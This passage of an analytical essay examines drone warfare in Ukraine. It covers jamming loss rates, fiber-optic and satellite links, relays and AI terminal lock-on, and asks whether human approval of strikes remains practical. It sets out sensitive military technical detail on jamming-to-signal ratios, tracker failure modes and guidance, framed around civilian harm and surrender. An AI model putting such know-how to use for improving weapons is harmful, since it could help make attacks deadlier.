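The team also turned down missions that it expected to fail because of weather, technical problems or interference. If those missions are counted, its success rate falls to between 20 and 30 percent. That implies 43 to 115 refusals for every 100 sorties flown, and Jajcay doesn't break them down by cause. If none of the refusals was due to jamming, enemy jammers stopped 14 to 22 percent of the missions that commanders requested. If all of them were, the figure would be 52 to 68 percent. The true share is presumably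 well within the range of 14 to 68 percent, so 31 percent is only a rough estimate.

The 31 percent figure may be too high for a sensibly run unit, because Jajcay says his commanders sometimes insisted on flying when enemy jammers were almost certainly working in the target area.

Jajcay put the cost of a sortie at about $500, so at a 43 percent success rate a hit costs about $1,160. If the jammed sorties had done as well as the others, the success rate would have been 62 percent and a hit would have cost about $800. On those numbers, jamming made each hit about 45 percent more expensive, which an army with plenty of drones can afford.

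But losses vary widely around this average, depending on whether a jammer is running. Jajcay found that FPV operations were "effectively impossible" while enemy jammers were on but possible when they were off. A crew facing a live jammer can't solve the problem by launching more drones. The loss rate may be close to 100 percent against a command post with a jammer that runs all day, and close to zero against a truck with no jammer. The first premise is strongest for well-protected targets, which are often the ones that matter most.

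Jajcay's record covers one team in one sector, which flew cheap drones with unencrypted analog radios. A pilot whose screen fills with static may have trouble telling whether the cause is jamming, a hill or a failing receiver, so some of the causes he recorded could be wrong. No comparable record from a Russian crew seems to be public.

### The contest over frequencies

The two armies have spent four years changing their signals to avoid each other's jamming. A drone crew can switch to a frequency that the local jammer does not cover. The defenders must then cover that frequency too, either by carrying another jammer or by spreading the same power over a wider band, which weakens the jamming on every channel. Bendett says the cycle from research to fielding has shrunk from years to weeks, or at most several months.

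Russia entered the war in 2022 with large jammers mounted on vehicles, and Watling and Reynolds describe an extremely high density of them in the Donbas that year. By May 2023 the Russians had thinned these out to about one major system for every 10 km of front, usually about 7 km behind it. They had also begun to give smaller equipment to ordinary infantry, and Ukrainian forces judged that each Russian line platoon had at least one counter-drone system, usually a directional jammer or a device for hijacking drones. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that Russia significantly expanded its use of drones and electronic warfare in the second year of the war.

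A jammer has to transmit, which makes it easy to find. Bendett said that large vehicle-mounted jammers became easy targets for FPVs, so Russia moved toward equipment that a soldier can carry in a backpack. Gregory Allen, who chaired the event, added that some drones home in on the jamming signal. A Russian soldier with a backpack jammer may therefore also carry a shotgun. The risk to jammer crews and the harm jamming does to friendly drones are good reasons to doubt that either army can jam the whole front all the time.

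Crowded frequencies also caused problems for drone crews. In the busiest sectors in 2024 and 2025, Jajcay saw as many as a dozen teams compete for a handful of channels, which enemy drones also used. A team could wait half an hour for a channel to come free. Digital radios that hop between frequencies had started to appear by mid-2025 but were still rare.

By then some units were switching away from radio-controlled drones. Russia was the first to use drones with fiber-optic cables on a large scale, in its own Kursk region in 2024. In September 2026, *20% to 70%* (Vivdych 2026) reported that such drones made up 70 percent of the Ukrainian National Guard's drones, up from about a fifth. Cable drones cost more and are harder to fly, so this shift is strong indirect evidence that radio links were failing often enough to be a problem. It also means that a loss rate for radio drones no longer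 describes the whole fleet.

Direct figures for 2026 are poor. In ArmyInform's *More than 4,500 drones ‘grounded’ in a year* (2026), a Ukrainian brigade's spokesperson said its electronic warfare unit had brought down more than 4,500 Russian drones over the past year and was now stopping 50 to 70 a day. The yearly total averages about 12 a day, so either the pace has risen steeply or the two numbers count different things. The brigade did not say how many Russian drones got through, so the share it stopped is unknown.

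Other figures from this period show that many drones still reach their targets. Ukraine claimed that its drones hit 107,000 targets in December 2025, according to Forces News (2026), and the Kyiv Independent (2026) attributes about 80 percent of all battlefield casualties to small drones. Both figures include cable drones and drones that drop bombs as well as radio drones, and Ukraine's claim is hard to check. Still, they would be hard to explain if jamming stopped nine attacks in ten.

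### Other wars, longer ranges and the sea

The figures from Ukraine come from cheap radios on a front that has barely moved, where both armies have had years to put jammers in place. An army on the move would have less time to set them up. Better equipment also makes losing the link less likely. Jajcay considers factory-made loitering munitions such as the American Switchblade more resistant to interference than FPVs, though he gives no loss rate for them.

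American drone strikes before the war in Ukraine were flown in the open skies that Atherton described, so they are a poor guide to what a capable enemy can do. China would be a different kind of opponent, and there is no public data on how well American links would withstand its jamming.

At longer ranges, drones often fail for reasons other than a jammed link to the operator. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* reports that Russia often loses more than 75 percent of its Shahed drones, which fly hundreds of kilometers to attack Ukrainian cities. Ukraine uses electronic warfare against them mainly to make them less accurate, by disrupting the navigation that keeps them on a preset route. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* cites RUSI research on Ukrainian long-range attacks against well-defended sites, where the obstacle is air defense. Neither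 figure is evidence about live approval, because drones that fly without a link to an operator can't lose it to jamming.

Intermediate ranges are more relevant. For three years, air defenses and electronic warfare kept both armies from using drones to cut off supplies well behind the front, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025). By August 2025, Russian adaptations had partly overcome those defenses.

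Operators have some advantages at sea. Bondar described Ukrainian drone boats that use Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to strike Russian warships 300 to 400 km away. No hills block the signal, and a Starlink antenna points at the sky, so it picks up much less from a jammer on a ship near the horizon than the equal antennas in the formula would. But a warship can carry a much more powerful jammer than an infantryman can. Underwater drones lose radio contact with their operators even without jamming, because seawater almost immediately absorbs the radio frequencies that aerial drones use.

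An operator can also lose a satellite link without jamming if the company that runs it cuts off access. On February 1, 2026, SpaceX blocked Starlink for Russian users in Ukraine. Within weeks, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026), the block was reducing Russia's ability to hit Ukrainian supply lines at longer ranges, and Russian forces were looking for replacements, including mesh networks, in which drones pass signals to one another.

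## Cables, relays and jam-resistant radio

Fiber-optic drones are the obvious counterexample to the second premise, that no practical means keeps the link between operator and drone open. Ukraine's military received 374,000 of them under state contracts in 2025, and over 92 percent of that number again by April 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026).

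### How a drone flies on a cable

A fiber-optic drone is much like any other FPV, except that a spool of glass fiber replaces the radios. One end of the fiber stays plugged into the pilot's control unit. The spool is on the drone and unwinds in flight, so the drone lays the fiber behind it instead of dragging it over fields and trees. Converters at each end turn electrical signals into light and back, and the same fiber carries commands to the drone and video to the pilot.

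A fiber-optic link has no antenna for a jammer to reach, and radio noise does not disturb light inside glass. Braszko (2025), in *Fiber Optic Drones*, an analysis for the US Army's lessons-learned center, adds that hills and thick walls don't block the signal, neighboring drones don't compete for channels, and the drone emits so little that radio detectors rarely pick it up. The picture is also sharper, which helps a pilot tell a real vehicle from an inflatable decoy. A person approving a strike over a cable therefore has more information than one whose radio picture breaks up in the last seconds.

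### What the cable costs

The fiber spool can weigh more than a kilogram, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), so the drone has to carry a smaller explosive charge or battery. For example, a small drone that the Ukrainian company F-Drones sells to assault squads carries a one-kilogram charge only six kilometers on fiber, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone maker is pitching its new five-inch strike FPV* (2026).

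The cable also makes the drone handle worse. Braszko writes that a long line makes the drone "sail", that the propeller can hit the line, and that circling an object can snap the fiber. He finds that fast drones rarely tangle, even in forests, but he gives no failure rate. Front-line crews are less optimistic. Soldiers told Ukrainska Pravda that the fiber still sometimes fails to unwind properly, and a squad commander quoted by DroneXL (2025) expected each operator to fail five or six missions in training.

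In April 2025 DroneXL put the price of a fiber-optic FPV drone at about $800, double that of a standard FPV. UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that demand from drone makers and data centers has since raised the price of fiber from about $4 to nearly $30 per kilometer, or from about $120 to nearly $900 for a 30-kilometer flight.

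Most of the fiber comes from China, where Russia buys centrally and in bulk while hundreds of Ukrainian firms and middlemen buy separately. Russia may therefore be able to outbid Ukrainian buyers for the fiber, even though it cannot jam the cable.

### How many fly, and how often they hit

Estimates of fiber's share conflict, partly because they count different things. In mid-2025 Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces put fiber's share at 15 to 20 percent of Russian FPVs, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's fiber-optic FPV drones on rise*. A Ukrainian military analyst told Ukrainska Pravda in January 2026 that it was at most 15 percent of all drones along the front. The Ukrainian analysis group Frontelligence Insight found 60 percent among Russian FPVs in certain key sectors, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force*. The 70 percent that Vivdych reported for Ukraine's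 National Guard in September 2026 covers one force and may not hold for the rest of the army.

The best comparison of results comes from a drone commander in Ukraine's Azov brigade, interviewed in *Inside Ukraine's Fiber-Optic Drone War* (Altman, 2025). He estimated that a fully working fiber drone has about a 50 percent chance of reaching its target, while a radio drone's chance can fall to 30 percent. These are one officer's round numbers, and fiber drones were less than 5 percent of his fleet at the time, but they suggest that jamming is only one of several reasons drones miss.

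At DroneXL's prices, a radio drone costs about $400, which works out to about $1,330 per target reached, compared with about $1,600 for fiber drones. The fiber figure rises to $2,400 at the $1,200 per drone that the Azov commander paid for a 10-kilometer model. Fiber is therefore poor value against a truck with no jammer, but it may be the only drone worth launching against a command post where radio drones almost never get through.

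Russia used fiber-optic drones effectively in its Kursk region, where Ukrainian troops depended on a single supply road. Sutea (2026), in *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*, credits the drones with helping to make the Ukrainian position unsustainable before the withdrawal of March 2025. Ukraine lost 25 percent more vehicles there than Russia did, an unusual ratio in this war, though other Russian weapons contributed to the losses.

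Crews also use the cable for ambushes. The drone lands beside a road, stops its motors and waits, while the operator watches through its camera and decides whether to attack what passes. RBC-Ukraine reports that Russian crews send fiber drones to destroy jammers so that ordinary radio drones can follow. A force with a limited number of cables can use them this way to restore the radio link for its other drones.

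### Stopping a drone that nobody can jam

Soldiers fall back on shotguns, nets, or running out to cut the fiber after the drone has passed. Magyar's Birds, the Ukrainian drone unit, claims to have a mobile radar that detects fiber drones several kilometers away so that its own drones can intercept them. According to CEPA's *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia’s Battlefields*, such radars have limited range and are easy to detect.

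The crew of a fiber-optic drone may be easier to find than the drone, because light glints off the fiber and, Braszko warns, several cables leading back to one position mark it as a target. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russian forces near Kostyantynivka were hunting Ukrainian drone operators in early 2026. Crews flying radio-controlled drones face the same threat.

None of these methods can stop every fiber drone in an area at once, as a jammer can with radio drones. But cutting the cable still breaks the link to the operator, so designers of fiber drones also have to decide what the weapon does when that happens.

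### Changing channels and aiming antennas

Radio remains lighter and cheaper, so both armies keep trying to protect it. In frequency hopping, the transmitter and receiver change channels many times a second, following a stored order that looks random to anyone else. The jammer must either follow the hops or cover every channel.

If the jammer has to spread its power evenly over 50 channels, the drone can get about seven times closer before it loses the link. A link that used to fail 2 km from the jammer would fail at about 300 m. Hopping between channels shortens this distance but never brings it to zero. Video benefits less than steering commands because it needs wider channels and so has fewer to hop between.

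The Ukrainian company Teletaktica makes frequency-hopping modems for drones. The Kyiv School of Economics describes them as reliable under heavy electronic warfare when combined with amplifiers and filters, but gives no loss figures. The Azov commander said the Russians respond to simpler changes of frequency by learning to jam the new channel, then quickly distributing the solution across their army.

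A directional antenna concentrates radio power into a beam, as a flashlight's reflector does with light. The ground crew can mount one on a motor that follows the drone, or use a phased array, which steers its beam electronically. Concentrating the operator's signal tenfold lets the drone get about three times closer to the jammer before losing the link.

A backward-facing antenna on the drone could help further by rejecting signals from a jammer ahead, but a small FPV drone has little room for one and constantly tilts and turns. Ukraine's larger bomber drones carry antennas that filter out interference with satellite navigation, but not with the control link. The Kyiv School of Economics cautions that even these may fail when jamming intensifies.

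### Relays

A relay is a second transmitter, usually on another drone, that passes on the operator's commands and the returning video. In the earlier example, the operator's 1-watt transmitter was 10 km from the drone and a 10-watt jammer was 500 m ahead of it, so the jamming was 4,000 times stronger than the signal. With a 1-watt relay 1 km behind the drone, the jamming would be 40 times stronger.

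The relay must also receive the operator's signal from 9 km away with the jammer only 1.5 km away. On the same frequency, the jamming at the relay would be 360 times stronger than the operator's signal. So the relay needs a different channel or a well-aimed antenna for its link to the operator, and a larger aircraft can carry the equipment for either more easily than an FPV can.

To fly an attack drone inside a building, the Azov unit lands a relay drone on the roof, which the commander said gives a very good picture. At the CSIS event, Kateryna Bondar described a larger version in which a fixed-wing "mothership" carries up to six FPVs toward the enemy, releases them and relays their signals. Every relay adds an aircraft that the enemy can shoot down, and Russia has been sending interceptor drones after Ukrainian reconnaissance aircraft since mid-2025.

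In a mesh network, messages can take another route if one drone drops out. Russia was already using mesh radio for its longer-range drones in late 2025 and sped up the switch after losing Starlink. A jammer beside the target needs only to drown out the attacking drone's receiver, however well the other drones can communicate. Euromaidan Press therefore overstates a mesh network's strength when it claims that a defender has to jam every drone in it.

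### Satellites and phone networks

A satellite antenna that points at the sky is hard to jam from the ground, whether at sea or in the air. In late 2025 Russian crews began fitting Starlink terminals to Molniya drones, cheap aircraft made of plywood and foam that normally fly about 30 km. The Institute for the Study of War reports that in January 2026 these drones struck moving vehicles along a highway as far as 100 km behind the front. Faster BM-35 drones with the same terminals reached Kyiv. The operators' footage shows drones hitting a bus as well as military vehicles, so a live link doesn't guarantee that operators choose lawful targets.

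SpaceX blocked Russian users of its satellite terminals in February, and Ukraine has since had problems with its own service. In October 2026, Ukrainian officials said, SpaceX cut off terminals moving faster than about 160 km/h. Service returned on October 24, but on November 12 President Volodymyr Zelensky said a new limit was keeping Ukrainian interceptors from catching Russian jet-powered drones, according to The Straits Times' *Zelensky says Starshield speed limited again, hampering Ukraine’s defences*. SpaceX denied any change. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, had said in October that the US military and ultimately the president decide such limits, but Donald Trump denied having made the decision, according to The Vanguard USA's *Zelensky Says Starshield Limits Are Back; SpaceX Denies It* (2026). The episode shows how much a military using a satellite link depends on those who control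 it.

Some manufacturers are now turning to satellites anyway because of price. A Starlink terminal costs about $300, a third of what the fiber for a 30-kilometer flight can cost. One drone maker said in Militarnyi's *Starlink Becomes Cheaper Than Coil of Fiber Optic Cable for Controlling Drones* that a pilot could fly a Starlink-controlled drone from a café in Kyiv.

A drone can also use a mobile phone network, with the nearest tower as its relay. Ukrainian operators reportedly did this in June 2025, when drones hidden in trucks attacked bomber bases deep inside Russia. But the enemy usually controls the network over its own territory and can switch it off.

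### Where a live link is practical

| Distance from the crew | Ways to keep a live link | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 25 km | Cable; radio where jamming is weak; relays | Supply and quality of cable, smaller charge |
| 25 to 50 km | Cable in some units; satellite; motherships | Price of fiber, weight, vulnerable relay aircraft |
| 50 to 200 km | Satellite; mesh networks | Provider can cut access; defenders can jam mesh near the target |
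| Beyond 200 km | Mainly satellite | Provider can cut access |

The first row covers most of the drone war. According to the Kyiv School of Economics, Ukrainian FPVs can strike every target within 10 km of the front. Most fiber crews work at 15 to 25 km, although Militarnyi's *Ptashka Drones Achieves 50 km Range with Successful Fiber Optic Drone Use* (2025) reports a manufacturer's claim of confirmed strikes with 50 km spools.

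The type of target matters as much as the distance. Cables work well for attacking dugouts, buildings, parked artillery and vehicles on known roads, even beside a jammer. They work poorly in air combat, because interceptors have to turn sharply and some now fly faster than 300 km/h. An army without satellite service may have no reliable way to keep a person connected to a drone hunting moving vehicles 100 km away.

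### Whether fiber refutes the argument

On one reading, fiber refutes the second premise. Armies have put an unjammable link on hundreds of thousands of weapons in a war with some of the heaviest jamming ever seen. Michael Carey grants this in his Lieber Institute article, but dismisses live approval as a safeguard that works only in ideal conditions. Crews, however, adopted fiber because conditions were bad. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover munitions that an operator steers by wire.

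Fiber may only narrow the case against requiring a human in the loop. In January 2026 the head of one Ukrainian brigade's drone service told Ukrainska Pravda that direct state supply met at most about a third of his units' demand for fiber drones. Cable also cannot reach most of the targets that drones now attack at 30 to 200 km. *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a commentary from the Singaporean research institute RSIS, counts 130 such Ukrainian strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026. It credits onboard guidance, which lets these drones home in on a target without a link.

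The second reading fits the evidence better. The claim that jamming makes live approval impossible is false within about 25 km, where the remaining objection is about price and supply. The claim is stronger at longer ranges, especially for an army that doesn't control its own satellites. But even for longer-range drones, the Kyiv School of Economics lists real-time communications that let operators cancel a mission or change the target among the promising developments.

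## Finishing an attack on a target the operator has chosen

With terminal lock-on, a person chooses the target and the weapon can finish the attack without a link to the operator, so a jammer beside the target cuts the link too late to stop the attack. The better this works, the weaker the claim that jamming leaves no option except machines that pick their own targets.

### From the mark on the screen to the impact

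Kateryna Bondar describes two Ukrainian systems in CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), which draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers. Drone makers told her that one of them, VGI-9, is one of the most widely used. The other, made by The Fourth Law, is a module with a camera and a small computer board. It costs about $50 to $100 and fits where an FPV's front camera normally sits. The company announced the current version, TFL-1, in July 2025, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor.

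A VGI-9 pilot first enters a PIN, so that Russian troops who capture the drone can't use its targeting. During the flight, the screen shows the link's strength and how far it stands out from the noise. If jamming breaks the link, the pilot can use a cruise control that holds altitude, speed and direction, which may carry the drone through the jammed area.

The pilot then searches for the target, confirms it in an enlarged picture and locks on. When The Fourth Law showed its module to CSIS, flipping one switch put a red square around a moving truck and gave the onboard computer control of the drone. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a similar test that NPR reporters watched in a field outside Kyiv. The pilot selected a car that an employee was driving and let go of the control stick. The drone, which carried no explosive, flew itself to the car.

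After the lock, a neural network, a program that learns from examples, finds and outlines the target in each new video frame, while another algorithm flies the drone. The flying algorithm doesn't need the distance to the target, because a drone and a moving truck are on a collision course if the direction from one to the other stays constant as they get closer. Many missiles therefore use a rule called proportional navigation. They turn several times as fast as the line to the target is turning until that line stops turning, which aims them at where the target will be.

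Human pilots find it hard to finish an attack when the video arrives late. CSIS puts the lag at two to three seconds, during which a truck moving at 10 m/s travels 20 to 30 meters. Lock-on helps with this problem even without jamming.

The guidance continues if the link fails after the lock, because the camera and computer are on the drone. While the link holds, a VGI-9 pilot can still make small corrections, for example toward a tank's thinner armor.

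The system must lock on before the link fails. In the earlier worked example, a radio that could withstand jamming 1,000 times stronger than its signal lost the link about 900 meters from the jammer. A system that locks on at 1 km would work there with little to spare, but one that locks on at 500 meters would lose the link first. According to CSIS, the portable jammers that Russian troops place around valuable equipment reach only about 200 to 300 meters, so a 500-meter lock is enough against them. RSIS writes that AI guidance eliminates the need for a communications link, but a system with terminal lock-on still needs the link until a person has marked the target.

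### Following one object and recognizing a kind of object

A tracker follows a target by its appearance. When the pilot marks the target with a box, the software stores the part of the picture inside it, either as pixels or as numbers that summarize its edges and textures. In the next frame it compares this patch with places near the old position and moves the box to the best match, and it repeats this many times a second. The software does not identify what is in the box, so it would follow a cow or a haystack as readily as a truck.

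Engineers train a neural network to recognize classes of objects by feeding it large numbers of labeled pictures. The trained network then draws boxes around anything that resembles one of its categories and gives each box a score. The Fourth Law's head of testing told NPR that the company trained its network on hours of combat footage to recognize vehicles, light armored vehicles, tanks and flying objects. ZIR, a rival Ukrainian system, has a longer list of categories, and CSIS reports that it includes infantry, civilian cars and minivans. A network like this can tell a truck from a haystack, but it gives two similar trucks the same label.

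A tracker can lose its target in several ways. A truck looks ten times as long from 50 meters as from 500, so the software has to keep replacing the stored patch with newer ones. Each replacement may take in a little of the road or hedge behind the truck, and the box can gradually slide onto the background. Smoke or trees can hide the truck completely. Depending on how its designers set it, the drone then flies on toward the predicted position, searches for the target again, or abandons the attack. The tracker can also switch targets if a similar vehicle passes close by and matches the stored patch better than the original does.

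Stepanenko (2025), in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a report for the Institute for the Study of War, describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet locked onto an armored vehicle, then swerved at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. The reason it swerved can't be determined from the footage. If the tracking box slid onto the debris, a network that recognizes vehicles might have caught the error.

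That remedy has a drawback. A tracker with no class recognition can only follow the patch it was given or lose it. If the software can also recognize trucks, it can find a truck after losing sight of its target, but that truck may not be the one the pilot marked.

Small cameras limit both methods. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested these drones for almost two years said in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognize targets at 500 meters, according to Stepanenko. This is believable because, if a camera spreads 640 pixels evenly across a 120-degree view, a truck 6 meters long covers about 18 pixels at 100 meters and fewer than 4 at 500. With 1,280 pixels across a 30-degree view, the same truck covers about 29 pixels at 500 meters and 15 at 1 km, but the camera shows much less of the surroundings.

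### The CSIS hit rates

Bondar finds that onboard guidance raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, so an attack takes one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

These numbers come from interviews. People in several Ukrainian military organizations and companies agreed that they were correct, but some of those companies sell the guidance, and CSIS gives no count of launches and hits. The drones-per-target figures may also be the success rates in another form, rather than separate evidence. If each drone succeeds with probability *p*, a crew needs 1/*p* drones per hit on average, so eight or nine drones correspond to a success rate of 11 to 13 percent, and 1.3 or 1.4 drones correspond to a rate of 70 to 80 percent.

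The size of the gain depends on how often crews hit without the software. The same study reports that most small, cheap FPV missions succeed about 10 to 15 percent of the time, while highly skilled operators reach 30 to 50 percent. For the skilled crews, a rise to 70 or 80 percent means 1.4 to 2.7 times as many hits, less than the "three to four times" in the study's summary. Novices would gain the most because the software takes over the part of the flight that demands the most skill. This fits the study's finding that soldiers learn the automatic functions in a day or less.

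Jajcay's record of his own team's sorties offers a rough outside check. The team hit and detonated on 43 percent of sorties, and lost 37 percent to enemy jamming, friendly jamming or interference from other drones. If those 37 percent had gone as well as the rest, the success rate would have been 68 percent, about 1.6 times as high. Counting hits that failed to explode, it would have been 84 percent. A success rate of 70 to 80 percent is therefore believable, provided that lock-on removes nearly every radio failure, including those that happen before the drone is close enough to lock.

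A hit also requires less precision here than with an expensive missile. Ukrainian crews expect the drone to land within a "reasonable radius". It will probably hit the tank, but not necessarily where the armor is thin.

Few of these drones existed when Bondar was writing. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of its nearly 2 million drone purchases that year. She told Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* that the real total might be much higher, and she estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of its purchases for 2025. According to the article, this would increase killing power twelve-fold. But if half of a fleet of the same size hit three or four times as often, total hits would be only 2 to 2.5 times as high.

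Sources also give different distances. According to Breaking Defense, the software flies the last 100 to 1,000 meters. CSIS says the range at which drones recognize and lock onto targets had grown from 300 meters to an average of 1 km in combat, and up to 2 km in ideal conditions. Three months later, Stepanenko found a much less mature technology. The manufacturer who doubted the cameras also called it "raw" and said it had trouble following moving targets, though it normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones. Both armies had meanwhile turned to fiber-optic cables. Ukrainian products varied widely in quality, and makers had more reason to show a visiting researcher the good ones, so Bondar's figures probably describe the best systems of early 2025.

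### Makers' claims and the 2026 trial

Most of the published numbers for the TFL-1 module come from people who sell it. Vyriy, a drone maker that fits the module to its ten-inch model, claims two to four times as many hits for about 10 percent more money. Defence Matters reported the claim and noted that nobody had published independent test data. *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone* (Smith, April 2026) reported the same factor of two to four for a different drone, the UB60D. Identical figures for two drones suggest that the number comes from the module's maker and not from separate trials of each.

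The soldiers' testimony reaches the public through similar channels. In Startup Reporter's *Ukrainian Defence Tech Startup The Fourth Law Raises Funding*, which reproduces company material, a brigade commander calls TFL-1 "a truly effective system." RBC-Ukraine, relaying *Le Monde*, reports that the first ten test launches all hit. That result would be unlikely if the true hit rate in those conditions were below about 74 percent, but nobody has described the conditions. A run with three misses would also have been less likely to reach a newspaper.

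The claimed range of the lock has also grown. *Le Monde* reported 400 to 500 meters, and the company gave a figure of 500 in Defence Connect's *The Fourth Law announces successful results*. By July 2026, DroneXL (2026) was reporting up to 1,000 meters for another drone, the Kolibri, against a vehicle moving at 80 km/h. Better cameras could explain the increase.

The module could be worth buying even if the claims are badly inflated. If it adds 10 percent to the cost of a drone, it pays for itself once a crew raises the share of its drones that hit from 30 percent to 33 percent. At the higher module prices that CSIS reports, it might add 25 percent to the cost of a $400 drone, and the crew would need to reach 37.5 percent.

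The best public test took place in September 2026, when Ukraine's defense ministry and Brave1, the government's defense technology cluster, ran seven companies' systems through one scenario. According to Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, each drone had to fly 2 km, lock onto a moving, lightly armored vehicle from at least 500 meters, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of the seven companies passed, which required two hits in no more than three attempts.

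If every attempt succeeds with the same probability *p*, the chance of passing is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. A system that hits 75 percent of the time would pass about 84 percent of the time, so six passes out of seven is a typical result for such systems. Systems that hit half the time would produce six or more passes only about one time in sixteen. On a test range, the better Ukrainian systems therefore probably perform about as well as Bondar's interviewees said.

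But the trial tested only the end of the mission. The published rules include no jammer, gunfire, smoke or decoys, and the crews knew that a vehicle was waiting for them. The ministry also announced that AI-guided hits had increased tenfold since the beginning of the year, without giving the number of hits at either time. If such hits made up 1 percent of the 107,000 targets that Ukraine claimed for December 2025, a tenfold rise would bring them to about 10 percent of a similar monthly total.

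The trial also does not show how much the pilot did. According to LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026), the drone had to lock onto the vehicle on its own. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* states that a human still decides on the strike. On a range with one vehicle, a drone that attacks the vehicle its pilot marked would get the same score as one that attacks the first vehicle it detects.

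LB.ua reports that Ukrainian forces use more than 70 systems with AI and machine vision to attack targets, and that more than 200 companies make AI drones. Terminal lock-on has therefore become a routine purchase. If it really raises the success rate to around 70 percent against targets that a person can find on video, letting the machine choose those targets can add at most 30 percentage points, and it wouldn't prevent the remaining failures that are duds and crashes. The stronger case for onboard target selection is for targets that no person can find in time because the link fails before anyone sees them.

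### The time in which nobody can intervene

If the link fails at the moment of lock, nobody can stop the attack for the rest of the flight. For a drone closing at 20 m/s, that time is the distance divided by 20:

| Distance at lock | Time to impact | Distance a pedestrian walks in that time | Distance a car covers at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 5 s | 7 m | 70 m |
| 500 m | 25 s | 35 m | 350 m |
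| 1 km | 50 s | 70 m | 700 m |
| 2 km | 100 s | 140 m | 1,400 m |

The time to impact depends on how fast the drone closes on the target, so it is longer if the target is driving away. Suppose a drone flying at 30 m/s locks onto a vehicle 1 km away that is moving at 80 km/h, or about 22 m/s. If they approach head-on, the drone hits after 19 seconds. If it chases the vehicle from behind, it needs more than two minutes, and the battery may not last.

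However, locking early to guard against jamming need not mean giving up control early, because the link often survives for a while after the lock. If a jammer reaches 300 meters and a drone flying at 20 m/s locks from 1 km, the operator keeps the link for the first 700 meters, or 35 seconds, and has no control for the last 15 seconds. A crew that keeps watching during those 35 seconds can still stop the attack, as long as the makers have given the pilot a way to break the lock. The small steering corrections that VGI-9 allows would not be enough to stop it.

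Even under remote control, a pilot flying at 20 m/s cannot respond to events in the last 60 to 80 meters if the link lags by two to three seconds and the pilot takes perhaps one second to react. Over a link that slow, locking on from 100 meters gives up only a second or two of human control. Many analog video links have much less lag, so locking on from that distance gives up more.

### Older missiles that guide themselves

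Militaries have accepted this kind of blind period for half a century. The American Maverick, an air-to-ground missile that entered service in the 1970s, first used a television seeker that followed the contrast between a target and its background. With the Javelin, a shoulder-fired anti-tank missile, the gunner puts a box around a vehicle in a thermal sight, waits for the missile to lock on, then fires. Nobody can steer the missile after that. The Pentagon counts such "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous.

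A missile that averages 150 m/s covers 2 km in about 13 seconds, while a drone at 20 m/s takes 100 seconds. The Javelin gunner locks on before launch and can still decide not to fire. The drone pilot locks on in flight, when the alternative is usually to lose the drone, so the pilot is under some pressure to mark whatever is on the screen.

Some older weapons also keep the operator involved after launch. Longer-range versions of the Israeli Spike missile trail an optical fiber through which the gunner can change the target or break off the attack.

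Missiles that locked on late, far from the person who fired them, have a worse history. In May 1982, during the Falklands War, Argentine pilots picked a contact on a radar screen and fired two Exocet missiles at it. A British frigate apparently drew the missiles away with a cloud of radar-reflecting decoys, and both then hit the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a converted merchant ship carrying helicopters and supplies. The missiles' own seekers had determined which ship they hit, and navies continued to buy such missiles after the war.

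Terminal lock-on applies an existing principle of warfare, but the weapon flies for much longer after the operator chooses the target, and the operator sees the target less clearly when choosing it. It is also cheap enough for armies to make that choice many thousands of times a month, often near houses and roads.

### When the scene changes after the lock

A civilian may walk up to a marked truck after the pilot locks on. If the explosion can kill within 15 meters, a pilot who locks on from 100 meters has to be sure that nobody within 22 meters of the truck is about to approach it, since a pedestrian covers 7 meters in the 5 seconds of flight. From 1 km, the radius grows to 85 meters and the area is about 15 times as large. Class recognition could in principle make a drone turn away when a person appears beside the target, but an adult half a meter wide covers only two or three pixels at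 500 meters, even on the narrow camera described above. By the time the software could recognize anyone, the drone would have only seconds left. Soldiers could also learn to stand beside their trucks to make the drone turn away.

Artillery crews can't recall a shell either, and a shell fired at a target 15 km away flies for most of a minute. But the shell lands near a place that somebody has checked, while a locked drone follows its target. A truck doing 50 km/h can travel 700 meters in 50 seconds, from an empty road into a village market, and the drone then explodes somewhere the operator never checked. Parked vehicles, bunkers and guns don't raise this problem, so a rule could sensibly allow longer locks on stationary targets.

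Surrender is the hardest case for automatic tracking. People do surrender to drones. A Russian prisoner quoted at the start of CSIS's study said he saw no Ukrainian soldiers, only drones, until he gave himself up. A pilot with live video can notice raised hands, but a tracker only measures whether the stored patch still matches, and raised hands change the patch very little. According to RBC-Ukraine, TFL-1 lets drones strike personnel as well as equipment after the operator loses control. A soldier can drop a rifle and raise both hands in 25 seconds but hardly has time to in 5. The law requires attackers to call off an attack on someone who is surrendering, and a crew that locks onto individuals from 500 meters in a jammed area can no longer do so. The case for a very short maximum lock distance, or for no lock-on at all, is therefore much stronger for people than for tanks.

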